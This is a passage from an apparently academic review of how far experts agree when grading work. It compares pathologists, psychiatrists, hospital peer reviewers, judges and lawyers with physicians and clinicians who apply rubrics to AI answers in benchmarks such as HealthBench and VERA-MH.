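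This argument works only if markers apply the criteria they publish, which Bloxham and colleagues doubt. They argue that markers can interpret loosely worded criteria only through standards learned from colleagues and earlier students' work, so a student who reads the criteria may get a false picture of how marking works. They recommend that departments spend less effort on writing criteria and more on discussing marks and agreeing on examples of each standard. Gibbs goes further and argues that relying on professional judgment makes assessment better, even though that judgment is unreliable.

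Rubrics also influence what people write. Brimi cites George Hillocks, who argued that teachers learn much of what they know about writing from the requirements of state tests, which don't reward writing outside a set formula. Several teachers in Brimi's experiment penalised the essay on abortion for delaying its thesis. The state's test discourages this technique, but Brimi considers it a sound way to approach a controversial subject.

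## How far doctors and lawyers agree in their own work

When doctors disagree, later events can sometimes show who was right, unlike when two teachers disagree about an essay. For example, what happens to a patient will support or count against a psychiatrist's judgment that the patient is likely to attempt suicide, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Jafari and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only marginally better than chance, which agreement statistics alone could not have shown.

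Some professional judgments can't be checked against later events, such as whether a fraudster deserved three years in prison or five, or whether a hospital's care was good enough. Experts who disagree on these questions may hold different standards, so their disagreement doesn't prove that at least one of them is wrong, as it would on a checkable question. Whether an AI answer warns a patient strongly enough is usually uncheckable too.

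### Breast biopsies

A biopsy slide is a good test of agreement because every pathologist sees the same thing. Between 2011 and 2014, 115 pathologists in eight US states each read 60 slides from a set of 240 and sorted them into four categories: benign, atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ or DCIS (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts), and invasive cancer. Their diagnoses matched those of a three-member expert panel 75.3% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for atypia. Borgohain and Mariathas cite the overall figure as a precedent for the disagreement in HealthBench.

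In another part of the research, 49 pathologists read the same slides twice, at least nine months apart. The table compares the results.

| Diagnosis | Agreement with the expert panel | Same pathologist, two readings | Two different pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 92% | 89% |
| DCIS | 84% | 84% | 79% |
| Atypia | 48% | 53% | 43% |
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 84% | 77% |

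The repeated readings measure occasion noise, which the HealthBench data can't. On atypia, pathologists contradicted their own earlier diagnosis 47% of the time and another pathologist's 57% of the time. In the other categories too, most of the disagreement found between pathologists also appeared between one pathologist's two readings. Differences in pathologists' standards therefore can't explain much of the disagreement. A few poor pathologists weren't responsible either, because departures from the panel's diagnosis were spread widely across pathologists and slides.

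The overall figure of 75.3% depends on the mix of cases. The researchers deliberately included many difficult ones, and atypia made up 30% of the slides, compared with 4% to 10% of biopsies in practice. Agreement in ordinary practice is therefore probably higher. Pathologists also had some sense of which diagnoses were uncertain. They matched the panel on 63% of the slides for which they wanted a second opinion and on 82% of the rest.

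The 24.7% of diagnoses that differed from the panel's were not necessarily errors, because the panel's diagnosis was itself an expert judgment. Its three members all agreed on only 75% of the slides before they discussed the rest, and there was no evidence that their categories predicted patients' outcomes better than the other pathologists' did. Follow-up can test a diagnosis only partly, because treatment may prevent the cancer that would have confirmed it, and a woman with atypia who never develops cancer may still have had a raised risk.

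Training and a sharper boundary between categories may make readings more stable. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists learned to score a protein in tumour samples against fixed cut-offs. They repeated their own reading 95.9% of the time at the 1% cut-off, with a kappa of 0.87, and 91.4% of the time at the 50% cut-off. But they read only 15 samples, and the two readings were on consecutive days, so some may have remembered their first answer. Grading DCIS is harder. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* reports kappas from 0.23 to 0.78 for different features of the grade, most of them below 0.60.

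### Psychiatric diagnoses

Psychiatry has something closer to a rubric. The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) lists criteria for each disorder, and a diagnosis often depends on how many of them a patient meets. For example, the fifth edition, DSM-5, lists 11 symptoms of alcohol use disorder. Two or three symptoms indicate a mild case, four or five a moderate case, and six or more a severe case.

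*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* tested how often clinicians using the proposed criteria reached the same diagnosis. At 11 academic centres, two randomly assigned clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions, without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. They interviewed as they normally would and then recorded the patient's symptoms on a computerised checklist. Enough patients took part to give precise kappas for 23 diagnoses:

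| Kappa | Number of diagnoses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60–0.79 | 5 | post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), 0.67; autism spectrum disorder, 0.69 |
| 0.40–0.59 | 9 | schizophrenia, 0.46; alcohol use disorder, 0.40 |
| 0.20–0.39 | 6 | major depressive disorder, 0.28 |
| below 0.20 | 3 | mixed anxiety-depressive disorder in adults, about 0 |

The result for major depression is striking because the disorder is common and its criteria had not changed since the previous edition. An accompanying editorial, *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, calls it "obviously a problem". The trial's report points to patients with several disorders at once as a possible source of disagreement. One clinician may record PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder, while another decides that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms. They could observe the patient in the same state and still disagree about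 the last three diagnoses, because they divide the symptoms among diagnoses differently.

The same criteria also produced much more agreement at some centres than at others. Kappa for borderline personality disorder was 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston, and for adult depression it ranged from 0.13 to 0.42 across four sites.

Jafari and colleagues argue that if clinicians struggle to agree about a patient they see in person, nobody should expect high agreement when they rate isolated AI replies. This is plausible, but agreement could be easier on AI replies because every rater reads the same text. In the field trials, a patient might tell one clinician something and not mention it to the other.

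### The quality of hospital care

Hospital peer review is the closest match to grading an AI answer. A physician reads the record of another professional's work and judges how good it was. When the patient has died, the reviewer may also have to decide whether better care would have prevented the death. That judgment can't be checked, because nobody can observe what would have happened under different care.

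*Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (Hayward and Hofer, 2001) reports 383 reviews by 14 trained internists of 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals. The reviewers rated 22.7% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable and 6.0% as probably or definitely preventable. Reliability was 0.34 for two reviewers. If one reviewer rated a death as probably or definitely preventable, the next had a 16% chance of agreeing and an 18% chance of rating it definitely not preventable. HealthBench physicians agreed more often, confirming one another's "not met" verdicts about half the time, but those verdicts were much more common, which makes agreement easier.

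These figures are typical. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2019) reviewed 23 studies and found kappas between 0.10 and 0.50 for a single review of whether a death was preventable. They calculate that, with a kappa of 0.35, a hospital would need an average of 8 to 17 reviews of one death before using the result for a high-stakes decision, such as a sanction. By the Spearman–Brown formula, that many reviews would have a combined reliability of 0.81 to 0.90. Few hospitals could review each death that many times, and few benchmarks have that many physicians grade each answer.

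Unreliable reviews also inflate the count of rare faults. Suppose 10 of 1,000 deaths were preventable, and a reviewer recognises eight of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. The reviewer would report about 58 preventable deaths, almost six times the true number. After adjusting for the variability of their reviewers' ratings and for how long the patients would otherwise have lived, Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5% of those who died would have survived three months or more in good cognitive health with optimal care. Graders could similarly overcount a rare but dangerous error that a rubric penalises.

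Reviewers agree less about what clinicians did than about how patients fared. In *Peer review of the quality of care*, they rated both for eight conditions. Five measures of outcome had reliabilities above 0.40, but no measure of process did. Some reviewers were biased towards higher or lower ratings, and physicians' ratings differed systematically from nurse practitioners'. The reviewers also couldn't distinguish between cases by how well they had been managed, which lowers reliability even without bias.

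Discussion can bring two doctors' ratings closer together without bringing them much closer to other doctors' ratings. In one experiment, 13 physicians reviewed 95 records of patients who had suffered serious complications in hospital, such as kidney failure. They rated each record independently, discussed their differences in pairs and rated it again. The reliability of their ratings of overall care rose from 0.35 to 0.58 within pairs, but only from 0.14 to 0.17 between physicians from different pairs. Agreement measured after two graders confer can therefore overstate how far their profession agrees.

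Larger groups don't always agree either. In *Anonymous group peer review in surgery morbidity and mortality conference*, an average of 49 surgeons and trainees anonymously judged each of 22 cases after a group discussion. On average, half of them saw a problem with the quality of care. Trainees were more likely than senior surgeons to identify a problem with the physician's work, while senior surgeons were more likely to call the care controversial or inappropriate.

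An institution may also have its own stable standard that is a poor measure of quality. *Is There a Relationship Between Facility Peer Review Findings and Quality* (2022) compared peer-review findings at US veterans' hospitals with other measures of the hospitals' quality of care. How often a hospital's reviewers criticised its clinicians was related to how often they had done so the year before, but not to the hospital's results on those measures.

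### Sentences, asylum claims and legal documents

Judges rarely decide the same case independently. For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, Partridge and Eldridge (1974) asked 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont to do so for 20 cases. The judges all received the same presentence reports, which describe an offence and the offender's background. In 16 of the 20 cases, they disagreed about whether the offender should go to prison. For one extortionist, the sentences ranged from three years with no fine to 20 years and a fine of $65,000.

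Partridge and Eldridge found a few harsh judges and a few lenient ones, but concluded that they contributed little to the disparity in sentences compared with judges who were neither. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein give more weight to leniency in *Noise*, where they reanalyse a 1981 survey of 208 federal judges who sentenced 16 hypothetical offenders. The average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges would differ by 3.8 years on average. Differences in judges' overall severity (level noise) and in how they responded to particular cases (pattern noise) were equally large, each with a standard deviation of 2.4 years. In HealthBench, by contrast, physicians' general leniency mattered very little, possibly because they can only choose between "met" and "not met", while judges can choose from a wide range of sentences.

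*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) used court records to compare how often US immigration judges in the same court granted asylum to people of the same nationality. In Miami, one judge granted 5% of Colombians' claims and another granted 88%, though both had to apply the same legal test, a well-founded fear of persecution. Chance differences in their caseloads are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

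Grant rates, however, measure only level noise, which is the variation in how lenient judges are on average. Two judges who each granted asylum in half of their cases would appear to agree perfectly, even if they would have granted it to different people. Later events provide only a limited check on these decisions, because a person who receives asylum doesn't go home, so nobody learns what would have happened there.

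Lawyers also make simpler judgments, such as deciding which of thousands of documents are relevant to the other side's request in a lawsuit or official investigation. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, had two teams review the same 5,000 documents from a completed US merger investigation. The teams agreed on about 70% of them, but much of that agreement was on rejecting irrelevant documents, which made up most of the set. Both teams picked only about 28% of the documents that at least one of them considered relevant.

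A lawyer can check a relevance decision by rereading the document and comparing it with the request, even though no later outcome will show whether the decision was right. Grossman and Cormack did this in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (2012) and concluded that most of the disagreements they examined came from plain mistakes and only a small share were close calls. So even judgments with no outcome to check them against can contain many errors that a careful second reading would expose. The same may be true of rubric verdicts, particularly when a grader has to find one sentence in a long reply.

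### Why one case predicts little about the next

Studies of medical reasoning have found that a physician who does well on one case may do badly on the next, a pattern known as case specificity. Borgohain and Mariathas trace the finding to Elstein and colleagues, and also cite a study of 6,342 medical students in which Norman and colleagues found that individual test items accounted for about 80% of the error variance in scores. Skill depends heavily on knowledge of the particular problem, and a doctor who diagnoses chest pain well may have little experience with rashes.

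A judge's severity can also vary with the type of case, which is a form of pattern noise. A judge may be harsh towards fraudsters and mild towards drug offenders, and adjusting for the judge's average severity wouldn't remove that difference.

Borgohain and Mariathas call Norman's 80% "strikingly consistent" with the 81.8% of variance that their own model left unexplained. The two figures are less alike than they look, because Norman's concerns how well students performed on test items and theirs concerns physicians' verdicts on other people's answers. Both results still suggest that a few cases are a poor basis for judging an expert.

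The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how many cases a reliable test needs. If performance on any two cases correlates at 0.2, a test with one case has a reliability of 0.2, and a test needs 16 cases to reach 0.80. The same arithmetic applies to choosing graders. A physician who agrees with senior colleagues on three practice answers may disagree with them on the fourth, especially if it concerns another part of medicine.

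### What explicit criteria and guidelines changed

Psychiatrists adopted explicit diagnostic criteria largely because they disagreed so much without them. The third edition of the DSM introduced these criteria in 1980, and *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* reports that they clearly improved reliability. A particular concern had been that diagnoses of schizophrenia differed between countries. According to *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, the difficulty of distinguishing schizophrenia from bipolar and schizoaffective disorder has now largely disappeared.

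The size of the improvement is hard to establish because the trials of successive editions were designed differently. In the DSM-IV trials, trained clinicians used structured interviews with carefully selected patients, and two of them often rated the same videotape. The DSM-5 trials used ordinary interviews and included patients with several disorders. The lower kappas in the later trials don't show that the criteria had become worse, because much of the earlier agreement may have depended on clear cases and shared information.

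In 1987, US federal courts introduced sentencing guidelines that convert features of the offence and the offender's criminal record into a recommended range of months in prison, much as a rubric converts verdicts into a score. In *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (1999), Anderson, Kling and Stith compared judges' average sentences before and after the guidelines. The expected difference between two typical judges fell from 4.9 months (17% of the average sentence) to 3.9 months (11%). The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, and Crystal Yang later found that differences between judges had doubled. These comparisons suggest that binding rules reduced level noise, the variation in judges' average severity. They don't show whether judges agreed more about individual offenders, or whether the sentences were more just.

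In the most direct test of a rubric in medicine, 38 reviewers in nine English hospitals assessed 692 records of patients with heart failure or chronic lung disease. The reviewers were doctors, nurses and other clinical staff, and auditors without clinical training. Each first rated a patient's care by their own standards, then checked the record against 33 or 37 criteria based largely on national guidelines. The intraclass correlation between doctors was 0.52 for the overall ratings and 0.88 for the criterion scores. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of about seven doctors' overall ratings would be as reliable as one doctor's criterion score. A broader review of 26 papers on case-note audits also found higher reliability with explicit criteria.

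Besides the shared standard, two things probably helped raise agreement to 0.88. A score based on more than 30 small decisions averages out many individual slips. Reviewers using the criteria also had to find facts in the record more than judge them, so even auditors without clinical training reached 0.61. When reviewers used their own standards, agreement between the professions was poor to non-existent. With the criteria, they no longer had to decide what good care was, because the people who wrote the list had already decided. The list may also have left things out, since criterion-based reviews can miss unexpected influences on a patient's outcome that a doctor reading the whole record might notice.

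## Experts applying the same rubric to AI answers

Experts who share a rubric should agree more than teachers or judges who use their own standards. When experts apply one rubric to the same AI answers, some groups agree almost perfectly and others only slightly more often than chance.

Two studies look closely at why experts disagree, and they reach different conclusions. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians grading HealthBench replies disagreed most often when the conversation lacked information. Jafari and colleagues interviewed three psychiatrists who had rated the same AI answers and concluded that the psychiatrists held incompatible views of good care. The difference matters because a benchmark's designers can supply missing information, but they can't reconcile incompatible views by rewording a rubric.

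### When HealthBench physicians split

The HealthBench verdicts come from 186 physicians and cover only 34 criteria, each of which OpenAI used for many conversations. The rate of splits was 22.5% for these criteria, but it might be higher or lower for the tens of thousands that physicians wrote for single conversations.

Borgohain and Mariathas tested several possible explanations for the splits and ruled out most of them as major causes. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the rate of splits by only 0.06 percentage points. Medical specialty also made little difference. A language model sorted the conversations into 26 specialties, and no two differed reliably in how often physicians split. The rate was 20.8% in family medicine, for example, and 24.1% in emergency medicine. Physicians grading within their own specialty split about as often as others, but the researchers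 had to infer physicians' specialties from the cases they had graded, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

The wording of the criteria had a small effect on how often physicians disagreed. Three language models classified each criterion's requirements as factual, procedural or normative (calling for a value judgment, such as whether advice is appropriate). Physicians disagreed more often on criteria with a larger share of normative requirements, but this share, the length of the criterion and the length of the reply together explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement. The models agreed only moderately on which requirements were normative.

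Missing information had a much clearer effect. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Uncertainty was reducible if it came from missing context or ambiguous phrasing, which a doctor could often clear up by asking a question, and irreducible if medicine has no settled answer.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Cases on which physicians split |
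|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The physicians were grading replies, not answering the medical question themselves, which may explain why they didn't disagree more where medicine is uncertain. Two physicians who don't know which of two treatments works better can still agree that a reply should admit the uncertainty, and check whether it does.

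Missing information is harder to deal with because graders may fill the gap differently. Suppose the man with chest tightness had not said when it began. A physician who pictured a twinge lasting a few seconds might accept "call an ambulance if it gets worse", while one who pictured half an hour of tightness would not. One psychiatrist Jafari and colleagues interviewed described the same difficulty: "I might imagine a different person than you do."

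The comparison doesn't prove that missing information causes the splits. Physicians split most often, on 30.0% of cases, when the criteria concerned whether the model sought more context. Requests for context may simply be hard to grade, and criteria about them probably come up more often when context is missing. Borgohain and Mariathas report no adjustment for the criteria when they compare the three kinds of conversation. A better test would add the missing details to a random half of the conversations that lack them and see whether physicians then agreed more often about the replies.

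Borgohain and Mariathas also play down the effect, because the uncertainty labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in splits. They conclude that most of the disagreement is structural and would remain even with better-designed conversations. But the share of variance is a poor measure of how much disagreement could be avoided. Because a case either splits or doesn't, even a rise in the split rate from 13% to 28% explains only about 3% of the variance. If physicians split on conversations with missing information as rarely as on the others, the number of splits in the table would fall by almost a third, from about 1,640 to 1,130. This estimate assumes that the missing information causes the additional splits.

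### What the unexplained variance contains

Borgohain and Mariathas treat the 81.8% of variance that their model leaves unexplained as noise, but it also includes real differences between replies, as an earlier section showed. Suppose every pair of physicians agreed on every case and still marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Differences between criteria would explain about 16% of the variance, as they do now, and differences between physicians would explain none. The remaining 84% would count as unexplained, even though the physicians never disagreed.

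A large residual is therefore not evidence that experts disagree. How often they split is better evidence, and by the earlier estimate from that rate, disagreement accounts for roughly three-fifths of the variance.

The mixture also weakens one of their main negative results. Adding HealthBench's labels for each criterion's theme and type to the model barely changed the residual. But these labels don't indicate whether a particular reply is good, so they could not have explained the part of the residual that reflects quality.

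Borgohain and Mariathas avoid this problem in a second analysis, which predicts whether physicians split on a case instead of what verdict they gave. The criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variance, depending on the method, and models that used the meaning of the text to predict splits did no better than guessing. These results are more informative, but two graders per case are too few to show how contentious a case is. If every case had the same 22.5% chance of a split, physicians would still split on some cases and not others, and no feature of the cases could predict which. With ten graders, researchers could distinguish a case that divides physicians five to five from one on which a single physician dissents.

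The same limitation affects the finding that physicians agree about clearly good and clearly bad replies and split on those in between. The researchers measured a reply's quality by the share of physicians who passed it, so with two graders, a 50% pass rate always means they disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas acknowledge that the pattern is partly a product of this measure. It became much weaker, but didn't disappear, when they estimated the quality of each case from the other cases.

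Nobody knows how many disagreements come from physicians who would change their own verdict on another day. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that this occasion noise could make up 20% to 40% of the residual, based on an analogy with pathologists' repeated readings of atypia. But atypia was by far the least stable diagnosis in the biopsy research, so the comparison may overstate how often physicians would change their minds about an AI answer.

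### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues studied fewer experts in much more depth. They wrote prompts in which imaginary users described problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, addiction or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). They varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts.

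Three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together discussing the rubric and practising on other answers. They then independently rated all 360 answers, without knowing which model had written each one, on eight factors. Each factor had a five-point scale with a written description of every level. The table gives each psychiatrist's average rating and the absolute-agreement ICC for a single rater. A rating of 5 is best on every scale, so a high rating for harm means the answer was safe.

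| Factor | Psychiatrist A | Psychiatrist B | Psychiatrist C | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 |
| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 |
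| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

All eight values are poor on Cicchetti's scale. Even correctness, which the rubric ties to clinical evidence and verifiable facts, reached only 0.204.

Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed most where mistakes are most dangerous. They measured disagreement by the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the ratings from their mean. It was 0.602 points for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD was statistically significant, but only 0.14 points on a five-point scale. The test also makes the difference look more reliable than it is, because it singles out ADHD, which had the lowest value of the ten categories. The psychiatrists disagreed about every topic, and probably somewhat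 more about the dangerous ones.

After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone and was fairly satisfied if it couldn't. B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure if it made the person close the chat. C stressed that advice suited to one cultural community might be wrong for another, and wanted answers to be open about what an AI can't know. Jafari and colleagues describe these as three coherent clinical frameworks. They argue that further training would not remove the disagreement, because to agree, somebody would have to give up a defensible philosophy, and that an average of the three ratings would represent none of the frameworks.

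### Different frameworks or different thresholds

A simpler explanation is that the psychiatrists noticed the same things in an answer but differed in how strictly they rated them. The ratings for boundaries fit this explanation well. C gave 92% of the answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that A rated 4. In the interview, C said that an answer earned a high rating only if it explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. For A, it was enough that an answer suggested professional help and didn't pose as therapy.

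The rubric's wording allowed both readings. Level 4 calls for a "clear role statement" and a recommendation of professional care when warranted. Level 2 describes an answer that has no disclaimer and "oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans". Many answers probably fell between these descriptions, because they didn't say they came from an AI but sensibly referred the user to a doctor and prescribed nothing. A could place them at level 4 for the referral, and C at level 2 for the missing disclaimer. C's reading is arguably closer to the text.

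Different thresholds lower the ICC in two ways. First, they create constant gaps between the psychiatrists' average ratings. For the boundaries factor, the published figures give a variance of about 0.82 between the three averages and about 0.4 within a typical psychiatrist's ratings, if B's varied as much as A's. By this rough estimate, leaving out the gaps would raise the ICC from 0.087 to about 0.26, which is still poor. Second, C's threshold made C's ratings nearly all the same, so they hardly rank the answers, which lowers even the 0.26 figure. C might have ranked the answers much as A did if the scale had offered more levels below C's threshold.

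A general difference in strictness can't explain the ratings on the other factors, however. B and C gave similar ratings overall, averaging 3.76 and 3.64, but they chose the same level only 31.5% of the time, less often than either agreed with A. C was much stricter than B about boundaries and empathy but more lenient about harm. If thresholds explain this, each psychiatrist must have had a different one for each factor, and a set of thresholds like that seems close to a view of what matters.

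The evidence for three coherent frameworks has weaknesses too. The rubric defines a harm rating of 5 as no foreseeable harm, so unless C used the scale backwards, C's high ratings mean that C considered the answers safer than A and B did. Jafari and colleagues interpret the ratings the opposite way, which would fit C's severity elsewhere. By the rubric's definition, B was the most worried about harm, followed by A, whose approach the researchers call safety-first.

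Jafari and colleagues also found that empathy and boundary ratings correlated at 0.40 for psychiatrist A, 0.90 for B and 0.05 for C, and infer that the psychiatrists had different ideas of how the two qualities relate. C's correlation would have been low in any case, because C's boundary ratings hardly varied. B's high correlation could be a halo effect. The rubric defines severity and likelihood of harm separately, but ratings of the two correlated at 0.91, so all three psychiatrists seem to have relied on overall impressions when judging harm.

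The interviews don't settle the matter either. The researchers interviewed the psychiatrists after the ratings and looked for explanations of the disagreements they had already found. People explaining their past choices may describe them as more principled than they were. Nobody rated the same answer twice, so we can't check whether each psychiatrist applied their stated view consistently.

The two explanations can both be partly true. C's demand for an explicit reminder was a threshold, but C set it because an AI can't know how isolated its users are or what help they can get. That is a real difference between C's standards and A's, but the two may be compatible, because an answer that said it came from an AI and also recommended professional help would probably have satisfied them both. B might have objected if the reminder sounded cold. The case for incompatible frameworks would be stronger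 with examples of answers that one psychiatrist rated highly for the same feature that another marked down.

The study can't show how common any of these views is. Each framework belongs to one person, and all three psychiatrists trained in the United States. The overall ICC of 0.269 has a narrow 95% confidence interval, from 0.245 to 0.293, because the study used many answers, but the interval accounts only for variation in which answers were sampled. Another three psychiatrists might agree much more or much less. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and say that other panels need to repeat the study.

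### Suicide risk with a more detailed rubric

Another group of clinicians agreed far more closely about chatbots' responses to suicidal users, after a first attempt in which they often disagreed. They were working on VERA-MH, a safety test by the mental-health company Spring Health. In the test, one language model plays a user, a chatbot responds, and graders assess the whole conversation. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) reports that 15 clinicians used an early version of the rubric, with at least three rating each conversation. Pairs of clinicians gave different ratings 57% of the time. They agreed least about whether the chatbot had taken appropriate action, where only 36% of comparisons matched. Belli and colleagues blamed the disagreement on limited training and rating categories that were hard to tell apart.

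The team then revised the rubric. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate 90 new conversations after training and calibration. Three clinicians rated each conversation. They judged five aspects of the chatbot's behaviour, such as whether it detected the risk and whether it guided the user to human care. They rated each aspect as best practice, suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm, potentially very harmful, or not relevant. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77.

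Disagreement between pairs of clinicians fell from 57% to 17%. Bentley and colleagues say that clinicians still disagreed 25% of the time, but that is the share of judgments on which the three weren't unanimous, so it can't be compared directly with the 57%.

The new rubric left less to the clinicians' judgment. They filled in a form with 30 items, each with its own definition, and the answers determined the ratings. The form also had a rule for the question that had divided psychiatrists A and C. Failing to disclose or remind the user that the chatbot was an AI counted as suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm, whatever the clinician thought of disclaimers. After every 30 conversations, the researchers measured the clinicians' agreement and gave them general feedback.

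The rubric, the clinicians, the training and the conversations all changed at once, so it's unclear which change helped most. All six clinicians also worked for Spring Health and learned to use the form together, so they may agree more than clinicians elsewhere would. Jafari and colleagues raise the same objection to longer calibration, which they think risks measuring conformity instead of independent judgment. Some conformity may be useful in a safety test, as long as outside experts have examined the shared standard. Spring Health did invite comments on the rubric from outside clinicians, researchers and people with experience of suicidal thoughts.

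Overall agreement was high, but some pairs of ratings were at opposite ends of the scale. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common combination was best practice from one and high potential for harm from the other, which made up 27.5% of disagreements. This is partly because the most serious fault determines the rating. A clinician who notices one missing crisis resource in an otherwise excellent conversation therefore moves it from the best category to the worst. In a rubric that adds up points, the same difference of opinion would have changed the score by only a few points.

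### Task, wording and procedure

Three more studies show how widely agreement varies outside mental health. In *MKA*, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) present a Google DeepMind benchmark in which AI agents produce professional documents such as engineering reports and financial spreadsheets. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) asked physicians whether models' short answers to exam-style questions were correct. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) asked physicians how treatment decisions bear on ethical values.

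| Study | What graders judged | Options | Pairs of verdicts that matched | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Whether a document meets a criterion | 2 | 99.8% | 0.996 (Fleiss' kappa) |
| Philipp and colleagues | Whether a clinical answer is correct | 2 | 84.1% | 0.61 (Cohen's kappa) |
| Bentley and colleagues | How safely a chatbot behaved | 4 | 83% | 0.77 (alpha) |
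| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether a health reply meets a criterion | 2 | 77.5% | 0.36 (kappa) |
| Chandak and colleagues | Whether a decision promotes or violates a value | 3 | 59.0% | 0.53 (alpha) |
| Belli and colleagues | How safely a chatbot behaved | 4 | 43% | not reported |
| Jafari and colleagues | How good an answer is on one factor | 5 | 34% | 0.27 (ICC) |

Raw agreement varies partly because graders had different numbers of options. Two graders are much more likely to match by chance when they choose between "met" and "not met" than when they choose among five levels. This is why the physicians who tagged ethical values had lower raw agreement than the HealthBench physicians but higher chance-corrected agreement. The last column contains different statistics, so small differences between its values mean little.

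Graders chose between two verdicts in both the MKA and HealthBench studies, so the number of options can't explain the contrast between them. Three experts in the relevant profession graded one document for each of 50 MKA tasks, and all three agreed on 99.7% of the criteria. About 30% of the verdicts were failures, so the experts weren't just passing everything. Singh and colleagues attribute the near-unanimity to objective, factual criteria. Each criterion states the value, tolerance or feature the grader should find, and almost all have a written justification that cites the source of the correct answer. An MKA expert typically compares a number in the document with a number in the rubric, whereas a HealthBench physician may have to decide whether a reply's advice is clear enough for a patient nobody has examined.

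Experts could still dispute the benchmark despite this high agreement. One expert wrote each task and its rubric, and another reviewed them. The graders had no say in whether a criterion was worth including, and experts can differ widely on that question. For this test, the researchers used only criteria with weights from 3 to 5 and removed some redundant ones that high-scoring documents had passed. Removing these easy passes probably lowered agreement, but leaving out low-weight criteria, including minor formatting checks, may have raised it.

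The German study gives the clearest evidence that agreement depends on what experts are asked to judge. Ten physicians, working without discussion or calibration, judged whether five models' answers to each of 200 questions were correct and rated each question as easy, medium or hard. The average kappa between two physicians was 0.61 for correctness, but alpha was only 0.21 for difficulty. Because the same physicians made both judgments, differences in people or training can't explain the gap.

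The physicians judged correctness using written guidelines with examples and a reference answer shown beside the models' answers. To judge difficulty, they had three labels and their own sense of what is hard, which presumably depends on what each of them treats every day. The reference answer probably raised agreement on correctness by giving everyone the same thing to compare with, as MKA's expected values did. A wrong reference answer would also have led them all to the same mistake.

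The German physicians could also abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Philipp and colleagues excluded these abstentions when they calculated agreement, which probably raised the agreement rate, since the physicians who remained were surer of their verdicts. HealthBench recorded only "met" and "not met", so a doubtful physician's guess would count as much as a confident judgment.

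In the study of ethical values, graders shared clear definitions but often disagreed about whether they applied. Chandak and colleagues wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two defensible options, such as discharging a psychiatric patient or holding them against their will. Eight physicians, two or three per case, independently judged whether each option promotes, violates or is neutral towards autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Their judgments matched 59% of the time. In 83% of the disagreements, one physician chose "neutral" and the other didn't. One chose "promotes" and the other "violates" in only about 7% of all comparisons.

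In the psychiatric case, holding the patient is labeled as violating both autonomy and justice in the published data. Few physicians would deny that it restricts autonomy, but its connection to justice, which the study defines as the fair distribution of benefits, risks and resources, is less obvious. A physician who answers "neutral" may simply have a higher threshold for saying that a value is involved. Physicians can disagree in the same way about HealthBench criteria that require a reply to address something "clearly" or "sufficiently".

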